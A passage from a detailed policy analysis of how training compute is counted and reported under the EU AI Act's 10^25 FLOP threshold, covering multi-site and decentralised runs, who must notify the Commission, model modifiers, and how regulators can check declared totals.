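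Treating all 12,000 chips as one cluster might save a coordinator work, but here it gives a higher total than counting site by site. Weighted by the number of chips, the average peak speed is 513 trillion FLOP/s and the average utilisation is 31.7%. Over 60 days, that gives about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while the site-by-site total of 9.8 × 10^24 is below it.

The pooled figure contains two errors that partly cancel out. The first is treating site B and the contributors as if they ran for the full 60 days, which raises the total by 17%. The second is giving every chip the same weight in the average utilisation, although a chip at site A performs about three times as many operations as one at site B at the same utilisation. Since the fastest chips here also have the highest utilisation, the second error lowers the inflated total by 12%. With other figures, both errors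 could push the total in the same direction.

The guidelines require a separate total for each period in which the number of chips stays the same, which rules out the pooled calculation. If all three groups start on the same day, the example has three periods: 20 days with 12,000 chips, 10 days with 10,000, and 30 days with 4,000.

Even then, the total depends on how the averages are weighted. For peak speed, the guidelines prescribe an average weighted by the number of chips of each type, which is correct because multiplying it by the total number of chips gives the combined peak speed. For utilisation, they call for an average but specify no weights. If the coordinator weights utilisation by the number of chips in each period, the total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6% too low. The correct weight is each group's share of the combined peak speed, which gives 9.8 × 10^24. Calculating each site's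 compute separately and adding the results gives the same total without any averages.

Both the site-by-site estimate (9.8 × 10^24 FLOP) and the pooled one (1.01 × 10^25) are too uncertain to show whether the true total exceeds the threshold. With the 30% margin that the Commission allows, the true total could be from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP based on the site-by-site estimate, or from 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.31 × 10^25 based on the pooled one. The site-by-site total would also reach 10^25 if site A's utilisation were a little over 41% instead of 40%. The coordinator should still use the correct calculation, because the duty to notify depends on the provider's estimate and the margin is not meant to cover known arithmetic errors. But measuring utilisation at site A would improve accuracy far more than refining the contributors' figures.

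### Comparing hardware with tokens

If the mixed hardware trained the model with 70 billion parameters, 9.77 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 23.3 trillion tokens. Site A would have processed 19.5 trillion of them, site B 3.5 trillion and the contributors 0.27 trillion. The coordinator can compare each figure with the corresponding logs to find errors too small to notice in the overall total. For instance, if the contributors' logs record 0.4 trillion tokens, their utilisation was nearer 30% than 20%.

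Now suppose the updates that entered the model used only 21 trillion tokens, or 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware sum is about 11% higher. Part of the gap may come from wrong utilisation figures, but the chips may also have done work that never reached the model. This comparison is useful only if the utilisation figures come from the chips and not from the same token logs.

### Rejected, repeated and lost work

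The guidelines don't cover late updates, machines that drop out, or checks on contributors. The last column of the next table is therefore an interpretation of the general rule, not the Commission's stated position. The token column assumes that the coordinator counts training tokens only from updates that entered the model, but counts every rollout it received.

| Work | Estimate from tokens | Estimate from hardware | Reading that the general rule favours |
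| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update that arrives too late and never enters the model | Leaves it out | Includes it | Leave out |
| Update that loses a comparison with others on quality | Leaves it out | Includes it | Count |
| Training steps repeated only to check a contributor | Leaves them out | Includes them if the checking machines are on the list | Leave out |
| Unfinished round on a machine that drops out | Leaves it out | Includes it up to the failure | Leave out |
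| Discarded private rollouts | Includes those received | Includes all of them | Count |
| Rollouts that the provider publishes | Includes those received | Includes all of them | Count |
| Useful work at unknown utilisation | Includes it without needing utilisation | Depends on a guess | Count, using tokens |

A late update counts like any other if the system eventually uses it. If the system discards the update, it changed only a temporary copy of the model, so it contributed nothing to the finished model's capabilities. Two of the available standards support leaving discarded updates out of the count. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, and Erben and colleagues also recommend ignoring them.

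Casper and colleagues disagree and want to count all the compute a developer spends on a project, partly because developers often train several versions and keep the best one. They argue that exempting discarded work would encourage developers to move compute into whatever the rules exempt.

This objection is much stronger for updates rejected on quality than for late ones. Suppose a coordinator trains 32 replicas in every round, tests their updates and merges the best 16. If rejected updates don't count, it can halve its reported compute while still benefiting from the choice among all 32. In a very similar case, the Commission's rule on synthetic data counts the discarded samples that made the selection possible. The same reasoning supports counting updates that lost a comparison, although the rule mentions only data. It doesn't support counting updates that the coordinator rejected because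 the file was damaged or the contributor had copied someone else's work.

In an open network, the total compute used can be much larger than the compute behind accepted updates. About three in ten updates in the Covenant-72B run went unused. At that rate, and with equal work from every participant, a run with 7 × 10^24 FLOP in accepted updates would have used just over 10^25 FLOP in total. The coordinator would need to know why it rejected the other updates before it could say whether the model exceeded the threshold.

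Error feedback carries unsent changes over to later rounds, so if the network rejects an update but the participant keeps the remainder, some of the work behind the rejected update can still enter the model later. That amount would be hard to determine from any log. A cautious coordinator would count the whole round if the same participant later contributed successfully.

#### Checking contributors

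Some networks check contributors' work by repeating part of it on another machine. This repetition does not change the model, so it resembles the recomputation of activations, which the Commission excludes. The hardware estimate will include it unless the coordinator subtracts it. In the mixed-hardware example, repeating 5% of the training on additional machines would raise the hardware sum from 9.8 × 10^24 to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

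The compute used for checks should probably count under the general rule when the checks decide which updates enter the model. If a validator measures how much each update reduces the model's error and then picks the best ones, its forward passes help to improve the model rather than only diagnose it. They usually add very little compute, because such tests use very little data.

Checks on rollouts can take more compute. Running a finished rollout through the model once is faster than generating it, but takes about the same number of operations. In the earlier inventory for a model near the threshold, generating 3 trillion tokens of rollouts took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so checking them all this way would take another 6 × 10^23. If the trainer uses the results only to catch cheating, the coordinator can reasonably leave this compute out. If the trainer also uses the probabilities from the checks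 to update the model, the compute contributes to training and counts.

#### Machines that drop out

A decentralised run can continue when a machine fails. According to Kryś and colleagues, the network can reorganise itself and accept a replacement, which gets the instructions and information it needs from the other machines. The failed machine's earlier updates count because they are already in the model. Only its work since the last exchange is lost, and under the general rule that work should probably be left out.

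This loss is normally small. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates every 38 minutes, so a machine that failed at a random moment would lose 19 minutes of work on average. That is about 0.1% of the work for a machine that stayed for ten days, but about 6% for one that stayed for five hours. A network in which most volunteers leave after a few hours therefore needs a record of lost rounds. In a more stable network, the loss usually falls within the error margin.

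Sometimes the coordinator restarts the whole run from an earlier saved copy, for example because training has become unstable. If the software restores the token counter along with the model, the abandoned steps disappear from the token log but remain in the chip-hours. These steps don't contribute to the final parameters, and what the engineers learn from them falls under the Commission's exclusion for lessons learnt by humans.

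#### Rollouts from contributors

The text is clearer for private rollouts than for updates, because the Commission explicitly includes the forward passes behind discarded synthetic data. Read literally, this covers a batch of rollouts that arrives too late, even though the general rule suggests leaving out a contributor's weight update that arrives too late. A provider could argue that the Commission includes discarded data because generating it was necessary for selecting the good data, and that late rollouts were never necessary for this. That argument is plausible, but it relies on the rule's purpose against its wording, so counting late rollouts is safer.

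The coordinator sees only the rollouts that contributors send. If their software discards weak attempts locally, a compute estimate based on tokens will be too low unless each contributor also reports how many tokens it generated. An estimate based on contributors' chip-hours would include the discarded attempts.

Decentralised projects may publish their rollouts on principle, or store them where any participant can read them. The exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data could then remove a large part of the compute total. Reading the exclusion this way is risky, as it is for any provider that publishes its own data. It is also unclear whether data counts as publicly accessible if people must first register with the network. The general rule favours counting the rollouts in either case.

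#### Unknown utilisation

A data centre can measure utilisation before and during a run, but a volunteer's graphics card may also be running a game. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure utilisation separately for several processes on one chip. They suggest using separate hardware for work that counts towards training compute and work that doesn't, which is hardly practical for volunteers.

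In the mixed-hardware example, this uncertainty affects only a small part of the total. If the contributors' utilisation were 60% instead of 20%, the total would rise by about 2%. That would be just enough to reach the 10^25 threshold, but the difference is well within the Commission's margin.

Guessing utilisation isn't accurate enough for a run that relies entirely on volunteers. If utilisation could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the highest possible total is three times the lowest, and no single estimate is within 30% of both. The coordinator should count tokens instead, since 6 · P · D requires no information about the hardware. If it needs a hardware check, it can have each machine run a short, standard training task when it joins and repeat the task occasionally.

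Payments can provide another check. Casper and colleagues suggest using the market value of compute to estimate work by outside companies that don't disclose it. If a network pays contributors by the hour, dividing the total payments by the hourly rate gives an approximate number of chip-hours. This number doesn't measure how much work the chips did in that time.

### Records for a run across many sites

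The records have to support two totals, one for all the work that the chips did and one for the work that counts. A coordinator should keep:

- for each training stage, the total, active and trainable parameters, the lengths of the training sequences, and the source of the starting weights with the compute behind them;
- for each site, the owner and operator, the type and number of chips, the number format, and the times at which chips joined and left;
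- for each replica in each round, the version of the model it started from, the tokens it processed, and whether its update entered the model, with the reason if it did not;
- for rollouts and other synthetic data, the model that generated them, the number of tokens generated, kept and discarded, and the date of any publication;
- for checks on contributors, the number of tokens involved and whether the results influenced training;
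- for failures, the time of the last successful exchange and any return to an earlier saved copy;
- for utilisation, the measured values, the method, and whether they include recomputed activations.

The reason for each rejection is probably the easiest item to forget and the hardest to reconstruct. A provider that records these reasons can recalculate the total if the Commission adopts a different reading. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend an itemised, auditable report that justifies every estimate and exemption. Erben and colleagues propose that providers supply a formula for each training stage, linked to the documents that contain its inputs.

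A 60-day run with 20-minute rounds and 24 participants produces about 104,000 of these per-round records, which fit in a small file. Detailed logs from every chip are harder to keep. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of chips in use, average utilisation and total running time. For a run across several sites, the coordinator should keep those averages separately for each site and period, because overall averages would repeat the pooling error in the mixed-hardware example.

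Providers also have to keep the file current after training. The *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, commits signatories to drawing up model documentation and keeping it up to date. The Commission's guidelines expect a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP to monitor actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of the model's lifecycle. In an open network, the coordinator therefore has to update a running total after every round, because additional participants can quickly bring the total to the threshold.

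Contributors may be impossible to reach after the run, so their software should send these records with each update. A network with no central coordinator would have to store the records in a shared ledger that every participant can read. Otherwise, each participant would have only its own log, and nobody could calculate the total.

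## Who must notify the Commission, and when

Under Article 52(1), the provider of a model must notify the Commission. A company that only owns the chips or keeps the logs has no such duty. The coordinator of a training run across many sites may therefore know that the total compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP but not be required to report it.

### What makes someone a provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Someone who only trains a model, or only distributes one that somebody else developed, is not its provider.

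Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge (Article 3(10), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*). The European Commission's examples include offering a model through a programming interface, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's computers and building it into a chatbot.

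The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 exempts other internal uses, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore might not be exempt, even if only its own researchers use the model.

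A developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when nobody has placed the model on the market. Read literally, the definition doesn't make the developer a provider yet. The Commission addresses this by looking at the developer's plans. When Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks if they were training or planning such models "with a view to" releasing them in the EU. A developer that trains a model purely for research and later decides to release it in the EU would probably have to notify within two weeks of that decision.

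### Companies, consortia and open networks

A company that trains a model in several data centres and releases it under its own name is the provider, even if it rents every chip. The cloud companies are not providers, because they don't release the model. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository also remains the provider.

If company A pays company B to train a model and then releases it, A is the provider. B has the training logs, so A's contract should require B to report the planned total compute before training and any later change to it. The Commission hasn't said whether B's knowledge counts as A's for the two-week deadline, but A would find it hard to argue that it didn't know the size of a run it was paying for.

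For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case and doesn't list the factors it considers. The definition of a provider suggests looking at whose name is on the model and who decides to release it.

Suppose four universities and a company train a model together on their own clusters. The company plans the run and publishes the weights under the consortium's name. If the consortium is a registered association with its own staff, the association could be the provider. If it is little more than a name, the company is more likely to be the provider. Supplying a third of the FLOP wouldn't by itself make a university a provider. The members can agree on who will notify the Commission, but their agreement doesn't bind the Commission.

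An open network may have nobody in the coordinator's position. Covenant-72B isn't a good example, because its organisers adjusted the training schedule and would be obvious candidates. A harder case is a network whose contributors vote on the model's design, whose software assigns the work automatically, and whose final weights anyone can assemble from shared storage. Each possible provider fits only part of the definition:

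- The contributors develop the model, but none of them controls its release.
- The authors of the software may have left before training began.
- The person who first uploads the weights to a public repository makes the model available, but may have had no part in developing it.

The words "other body" might cover the contributors as a group. But a group with no legal entity, officers or address has nobody to sign a notification or receive a decision. It is also unclear whether volunteers who give away a model engage in a commercial activity. A network that pays contributors in tradable tokens looks more commercial than one that pays nothing.

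The Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk, but that wouldn't establish who has to carry out the duties. The Commission might assign them to the first company that builds the weights into a product for the EU market. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider when the original developer has excluded the EU, but they have no rule for a developer that nobody can identify.

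### Developers outside the EU

The duty to notify applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A developer in China or the United States that uploads weights for download in the EU has the same duty as a French one.

Developers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they release the model there. Notification can be due months earlier, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has a representative. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission tells providers to file through EU SEND, its platform for confidential documents. Once appointed, a representative can file for the provider.

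A developer may supply a model to a company outside the EU that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer is still the provider of the model unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider. That company has to report the compute of a model it didn't train, so it should get the total from the developer before launch.

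### Modifying someone else's model

The Commission uses the term "downstream modifier" for a company that changes another provider's model without acting on that provider's behalf. It considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion for this is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

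The criterion is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. For a dense model that the modifier trains in full, a third of the original compute means a third as many tokens as in the original training, whatever the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is another 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

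A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the additional duties for such models. If the original was trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification using just over 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to trigger these duties.

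Which compute counts in the comparison depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it does, the cumulative total counts, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. Otherwise, only compute spent on parameter updates counts. For example, a modifier that spends 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, including 1.5 × 10^24 on generating rollouts, would count only 2.0 × 10^24 if the original model has no systemic risk.

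Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers, which can make it unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the original provider would count as the modifier.

#### When the original total is unknown

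A modifier may have no way of learning or estimating how much compute went into the original. The Commission then replaces the criterion with a fixed value:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the value is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If it doesn't, the value is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The lower value can be very strict. If the original model was trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, one third of the total is 3.0 × 10^24, or 90 times the lower value. If that model has 100 billion parameters, a modifier that knows the total can train it on 5 trillion tokens before becoming a provider, but only on 56 billion if it has to use the fixed value. Modifiers should therefore first look for published parameter and token counts, because with both they can estimate the total and don't need the fixed values.

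### A chain that crosses the threshold

Company A trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection with A, trains the model on another 4.2 trillion tokens, which takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases the result under its own name. Training the new weights took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but B used only 28% as much compute as A.

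B's work doesn't require A to notify. A's own model is still at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because later development belongs to the same model only if the original provider does it or has it done. A would have to notify if it adopted B's weights for its own next release, because it would then have to count the full 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

Whether B must notify is less clear, because two of the Commission's rules support different answers. A's compute counts towards B's model under the rule on reused weights. This puts the model above 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(2). But B isn't the model's provider under the one-third rule, and only a provider has to notify.

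Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this case, so any answer is an interpretation. The most natural reading is probably that the one-third rule applies first, because it determines whether B is a provider, and the rule on reused weights covers only what providers must count. Under that reading, nobody would have to notify the Commission, even though a model above the threshold is on the market.

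There are good arguments against this reading. The one-third figure is only indicative, and a model that becomes subject to the presumption of high-impact capabilities has arguably undergone a significant change in systemic risk. B also meets the Act's definition of a provider, because it develops a model and releases it under its own name, and non-binding guidelines can't remove a duty the Act imposes. On the other hand, 28% more compute may change a model very little, and crossing the threshold for the presumption doesn't make that change any larger.

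Erben and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They advise that when one company continues training another's model, notification should follow once the original and added compute together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. This supports counting 1.15 × 10^25, but they don't say which company should notify, and their study doesn't represent the Commission's position. It would be sensible for B to ask the AI Office before it starts training.

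Small changes to the example give clearer answers. The next table lists compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, all of it used for parameter updates.

| A's training | B's addition | B's share of A's compute | Combined | Who has to notify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0 | 2.5 | 28% | 11.5 | Unsettled, probably nobody |
| 9.0 | 2.5, on A's behalf | 28% | 11.5 | A |
| 9.0 | 3.1 | 34% | 12.1 | B |
| 6.0 | 2.5 | 42% | 8.5 | Nobody, although B is a provider |
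| 12.0 | 2.5 | 21% | 14.5 | A, for the original model |
| 12.0 | 4.5 | 38% | 16.5 | A for the original, B for the modified model |

The answer depends on whether B acts on A's behalf, so two companies could try to avoid notification by presenting a joint project as an independent modification. The Commission would presumably look at their contracts and at who controlled the weights.

Oddly, the fixed values make B clearly a provider only when it can't find out or estimate how much compute A used, because its limit then falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. But in that case B can't tell whether the combined total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If A publishes the figure, B can see that the total is above the threshold, but it can also argue that it isn't a provider.

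When a model is modified more than once, the Commission doesn't specify which version counts as the "original model". Suppose company C adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to B's model, for a combined 1.5 × 10^25. C's addition is more than a third of A's compute (one third is 3.0 × 10^24) but less than a third of the total compute behind B's model, including A's (one third is 3.8 × 10^24). If the original model is always the latest version, three modifiers in a row could more than double the compute without any of them becoming a provider.

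### When the two weeks begin

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. The deadline is the same after the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026.

The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If a company approves a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and plans to start on 20 March, it has to notify by 15 March, rather than when the run reaches 10^25 FLOP.

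A notification should include the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The unrounded total determines whether the model exceeds the threshold. For example, a total of 1.02 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold but rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself. In such a case, the provider should include the unrounded figure in its explanation.

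#### A forecast below the threshold

A provider that expects to use 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify on the basis of that estimate. But with the 30% margin, the true total could be anywhere from 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. If every value in this range is equally likely, the chance that the total exceeds 10^25 is about one in five. If the errors follow a bell curve and the range covers 95% of cases, the chance is about one in eight.

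According to the Commission, a provider may have to notify it once the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". The Commission doesn't define that phrase as a probability. A chance of one in five or one in eight probably isn't enough, especially since the Commission instructs providers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold, not the top of the estimate's range. But the provider has only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP left before the threshold, and training a model with 100 billion parameters on another 2.5 trillion tokens would use that up.

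The provider therefore has to keep its forecast up to date. Suppose the 8.5 × 10^24 consists of 7.6 × 10^24 for pre-training and 0.9 × 10^24 for later stages. Pre-training takes 8.0 × 10^24, and the team then decides to expand reinforcement learning, which brings the later stages to 2.2 × 10^24. The new total is 1.02 × 10^25, so the two weeks begin when the team adopts this plan. Even if nobody notices in advance, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the total passes 10^25.

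A provider this close to the threshold can also talk to the AI Office informally during training, which the Commission encourages. Doing so is easier before the extra reinforcement learning starts.

#### Forecasts for open networks

People planning a training run on an open network can know that it will cross the threshold before they know who will contribute. For example, pre-training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, counted across all replicas, takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware affects only how long this takes. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 35 days, while 1,000 would need almost a year.

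The two weeks should therefore start when the network commits to the plan, for example on the day its members approve the configuration. The run may fall short of its target if too few participants join, but a company's run may also fall short if the company loses its funding. Training on a planned 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and private rollouts and some rejected updates could take the total past the threshold.

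Some networks may set no target and train for as long as people contribute, so the organisers have to extrapolate. If the total is 8.8 × 10^24 and grows by 3 × 10^23 a week, it will reach 10^25 in four weeks, so the organisers already know enough to notify.

### A proposal for notification in stages

Erben and colleagues examined when developers can know that a run will exceed the threshold. Their timings are approximate because there is little public information about how companies plan their runs.

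| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Maximum available compute and a rough model size |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model design, approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Training settings that work in smaller runs |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved hardware |
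| Start of training | First day | Measured speed of the hardware |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Actual compute |

They recommend a first notification when a company commits its resources, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. Their timings for the first stage don't quite agree, since the study's summary puts the final decisions on compute three to four weeks before training. The timing affects whether the Commission hears before training starts. With a two-week deadline, a company that commits its resources three weeks before training would have to notify the Commission before the run starts, but one that commits them two days before might not notify it until 12 days into the run.

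The first notification would contain much more than the Commission now asks for. It would cover the number and type of chips in each training phase, expected utilisation, number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. For geographically distributed runs, it might also cover the network. These details would help the AI Office check the estimate, but they would be of little use for assessing risk because there isn't a model to test yet, which is the main reason for the later stages.

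The Commission adopted the early estimate but not the three-stage procedure. Its guidelines require one notification about crossing the threshold, and it gets the later information mostly through the provider's other duties.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers who update a model continuously, and never commit to a single large run, notify the Commission when they adopt a training programme that they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period. They don't propose how long that period should be. A longer period gives the regulator more warning but requires developers to forecast training that they may never carry out.

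### Contesting the classification

A provider contests the presumption when it notifies the Commission, so it may have two weeks to argue its case for a model that doesn't exist yet. It can estimate the model's benchmark scores by extrapolating from smaller models, and Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned architecture with existing models. They also mention that a regulator could ask developers to predict later test results from early ones, which would show how well developers understand their models.

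If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can see its file and respond. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

The additional duties don't always start on the date of the decision:

| Event | When the additional duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Commission rejects the arguments | From the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk |
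| Commission accepts the arguments | From that moment until it informs the provider of the acceptance |
| Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | From the moment it informs the provider |
| Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | From the moment the model met the condition |

A provider therefore gains no time by submitting weak arguments or staying silent, and silence also exposes it to a fine. After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

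Under Article 52(5), a provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation six months after it was made. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. If the Commission instead rejects a provider's arguments against the 10^25 presumption, Article 52 gives the provider no equivalent right to reassessment, even if newer models have since far surpassed its own.

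## Checking a declared total and finding undeclared runs

A provider that stays silent still has the additional duties, but the Commission can enforce them only if it learns of the model and has a sound figure for its compute. If a provider reports too low a total, the Commission has to test that figure against other facts about a model it already knows about. If the provider never reports the run, the Commission first has to discover that somebody trained a large model.

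The totals most worth checking are those just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Providers below the threshold record their compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only on request. Many open-weight developers below the threshold don't have to prepare that documentation, so they may not declare a total until the Commission asks for one.

### Comparing a provider's own figures

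Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to give the computational resources used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. With this information, the AI Office can start comparing a compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on the hardware. Erben and colleagues consider this check highly feasible and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

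That test is too coarse near the threshold. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be understating its compute by a factor of only 2.2, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For gaps this small, the regulator has to ask for the inputs behind each estimate.

A useful check is to calculate the utilisation that a declared total implies. Suppose a developer reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens, and says that it used 16,000 H100 chips for 50 days. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is 12%, well below the usual 20% to 60%. The chips may have stood idle or run experiments that don't count towards the total, but the AI Office can now ask the developer how it used them for the rest of the time.

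Energy consumption gives a third estimate. If the same developer reports 12 gigawatt-hours, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of server and cooling power (an assumed figure), the chips ran for about 8.6 million hours. At 20% to 60% utilisation, that is between 6.1 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Energy data could therefore reveal a declared total that is ten times too low, but it couldn't show whether this model is above or below the threshold.

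If the regulator has the weights, it can count the parameters itself. It can't determine the number of training tokens from the weights, so it always has to rely on records for that figure. The provider supplies all the records, so a consistent set of false figures would pass. Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing different providers with each other, which would make an odd figure stand out but wouldn't prove fraud. Direct proof would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

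### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose records are a source outside the developer's control. These companies already collect data for billing and maintenance on the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network and the power drawn. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates using these records as possible today.

A regulator would want to know what kind of work the chips did and how much of it. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, rented to one customer for weeks, suggest a large training run. Software can refine that guess using patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 jobs would get the wrong label, so a regulator could use a label as a reason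 to ask questions but not as sufficient evidence for a finding. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when a customer disguises the workload.

The amount of work is harder to determine than its type. Multiplying the number of chips by hours, peak speed and an assumed utilisation gives the compute available to the customer. Data on traffic between the chips makes the estimate more precise. Erben and colleagues regard both estimates as upper limits on the size of a training run, because the customer may also have used the chips for other things.

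EU law gives the Commission no easy way to get these records from the cloud company. Article 91 covers requests to providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company that only rents out chips isn't one. Also, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission can instead ask the model's provider for its invoices, and Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could volunteer cloud records as proof of compliance. These records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the model developer belong to the same group.

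Chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their operations would avoid much of this dependence on trust. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to put into enough chips. Even then, a meter would also count operations that the Act leaves out.

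### Looking for undeclared runs

#### Customer identification

Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of compute, as banks must do with their customers to prevent money laundering. They would record who owns and controls the customer and what it plans to use the chips for. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, the companies would also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

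This would identify possible developers fairly reliably, but chip-hours give only a rough upper limit on training compute. The AI Act places no such duty on cloud companies. A 2023 US executive order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

#### Registers of large clusters

A regulator could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of the data is public. Meta, for example, announced it was buying 350,000 H100 chips. Owners could be required to report the rest, and chip sellers to report large sales. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

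The US order set its reporting line for clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. That would be far too high for the EU's purpose. At half its peak speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days, and one a tenth of the size, which would go unreported, needs only about three weeks. A lower line would cover more clusters that never train a general-purpose model. The AI Act doesn't provide for a register of clusters, and a register would only show who could have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

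Power use can reveal a large unregistered cluster, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

#### Inference from benchmark results

Language models tend to improve predictably with more training compute, so a regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its test results. This method requires only access to the model, which makes it a convenient spot check for models whose providers claim to be far below the threshold.

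The estimate is imprecise because large differences in compute produce small differences in performance. On the DiLoCo study's fitted curve for four replicas, a 1% error in measuring loss produces an error of about 22% in the compute estimate. Differences in data and methods matter even more. A regulator judging by MMLU scores would have put Covenant-72B's compute close to Llama 2 70B's, although Llama 2 70B used about 75% more. A student model distilled from a strong teacher could also seem to have used much more compute than it did.

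The Commission can test any model that is available to the public, and can demand access for a formal evaluation. A very high score may matter even if it is weak evidence of how many FLOP the training used, because it can support designating the model as one with systemic risk.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a run that left no public trace, and may have the logs to prove its size. Of these methods, this is the only one that already has a dedicated EU channel. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, and the AI Office runs an anonymous inbox through which it can ask follow-up questions. The inbox is for people with a professional connection to a provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). That clearly includes engineers and contractors, but it is less clear whether it includes a cloud company's technician.

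The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. That channel doesn't cover the duty to notify, which is in Article 52, but a provider that hides a model's size will usually also be neglecting its duties under Article 55.

How much the regulator learns from a person depends on what that person can see. A copy of the training log could be more precise than any outside estimate, but a rumour about a big run might justify only a request for information.

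### Powers and procedure since August 2026

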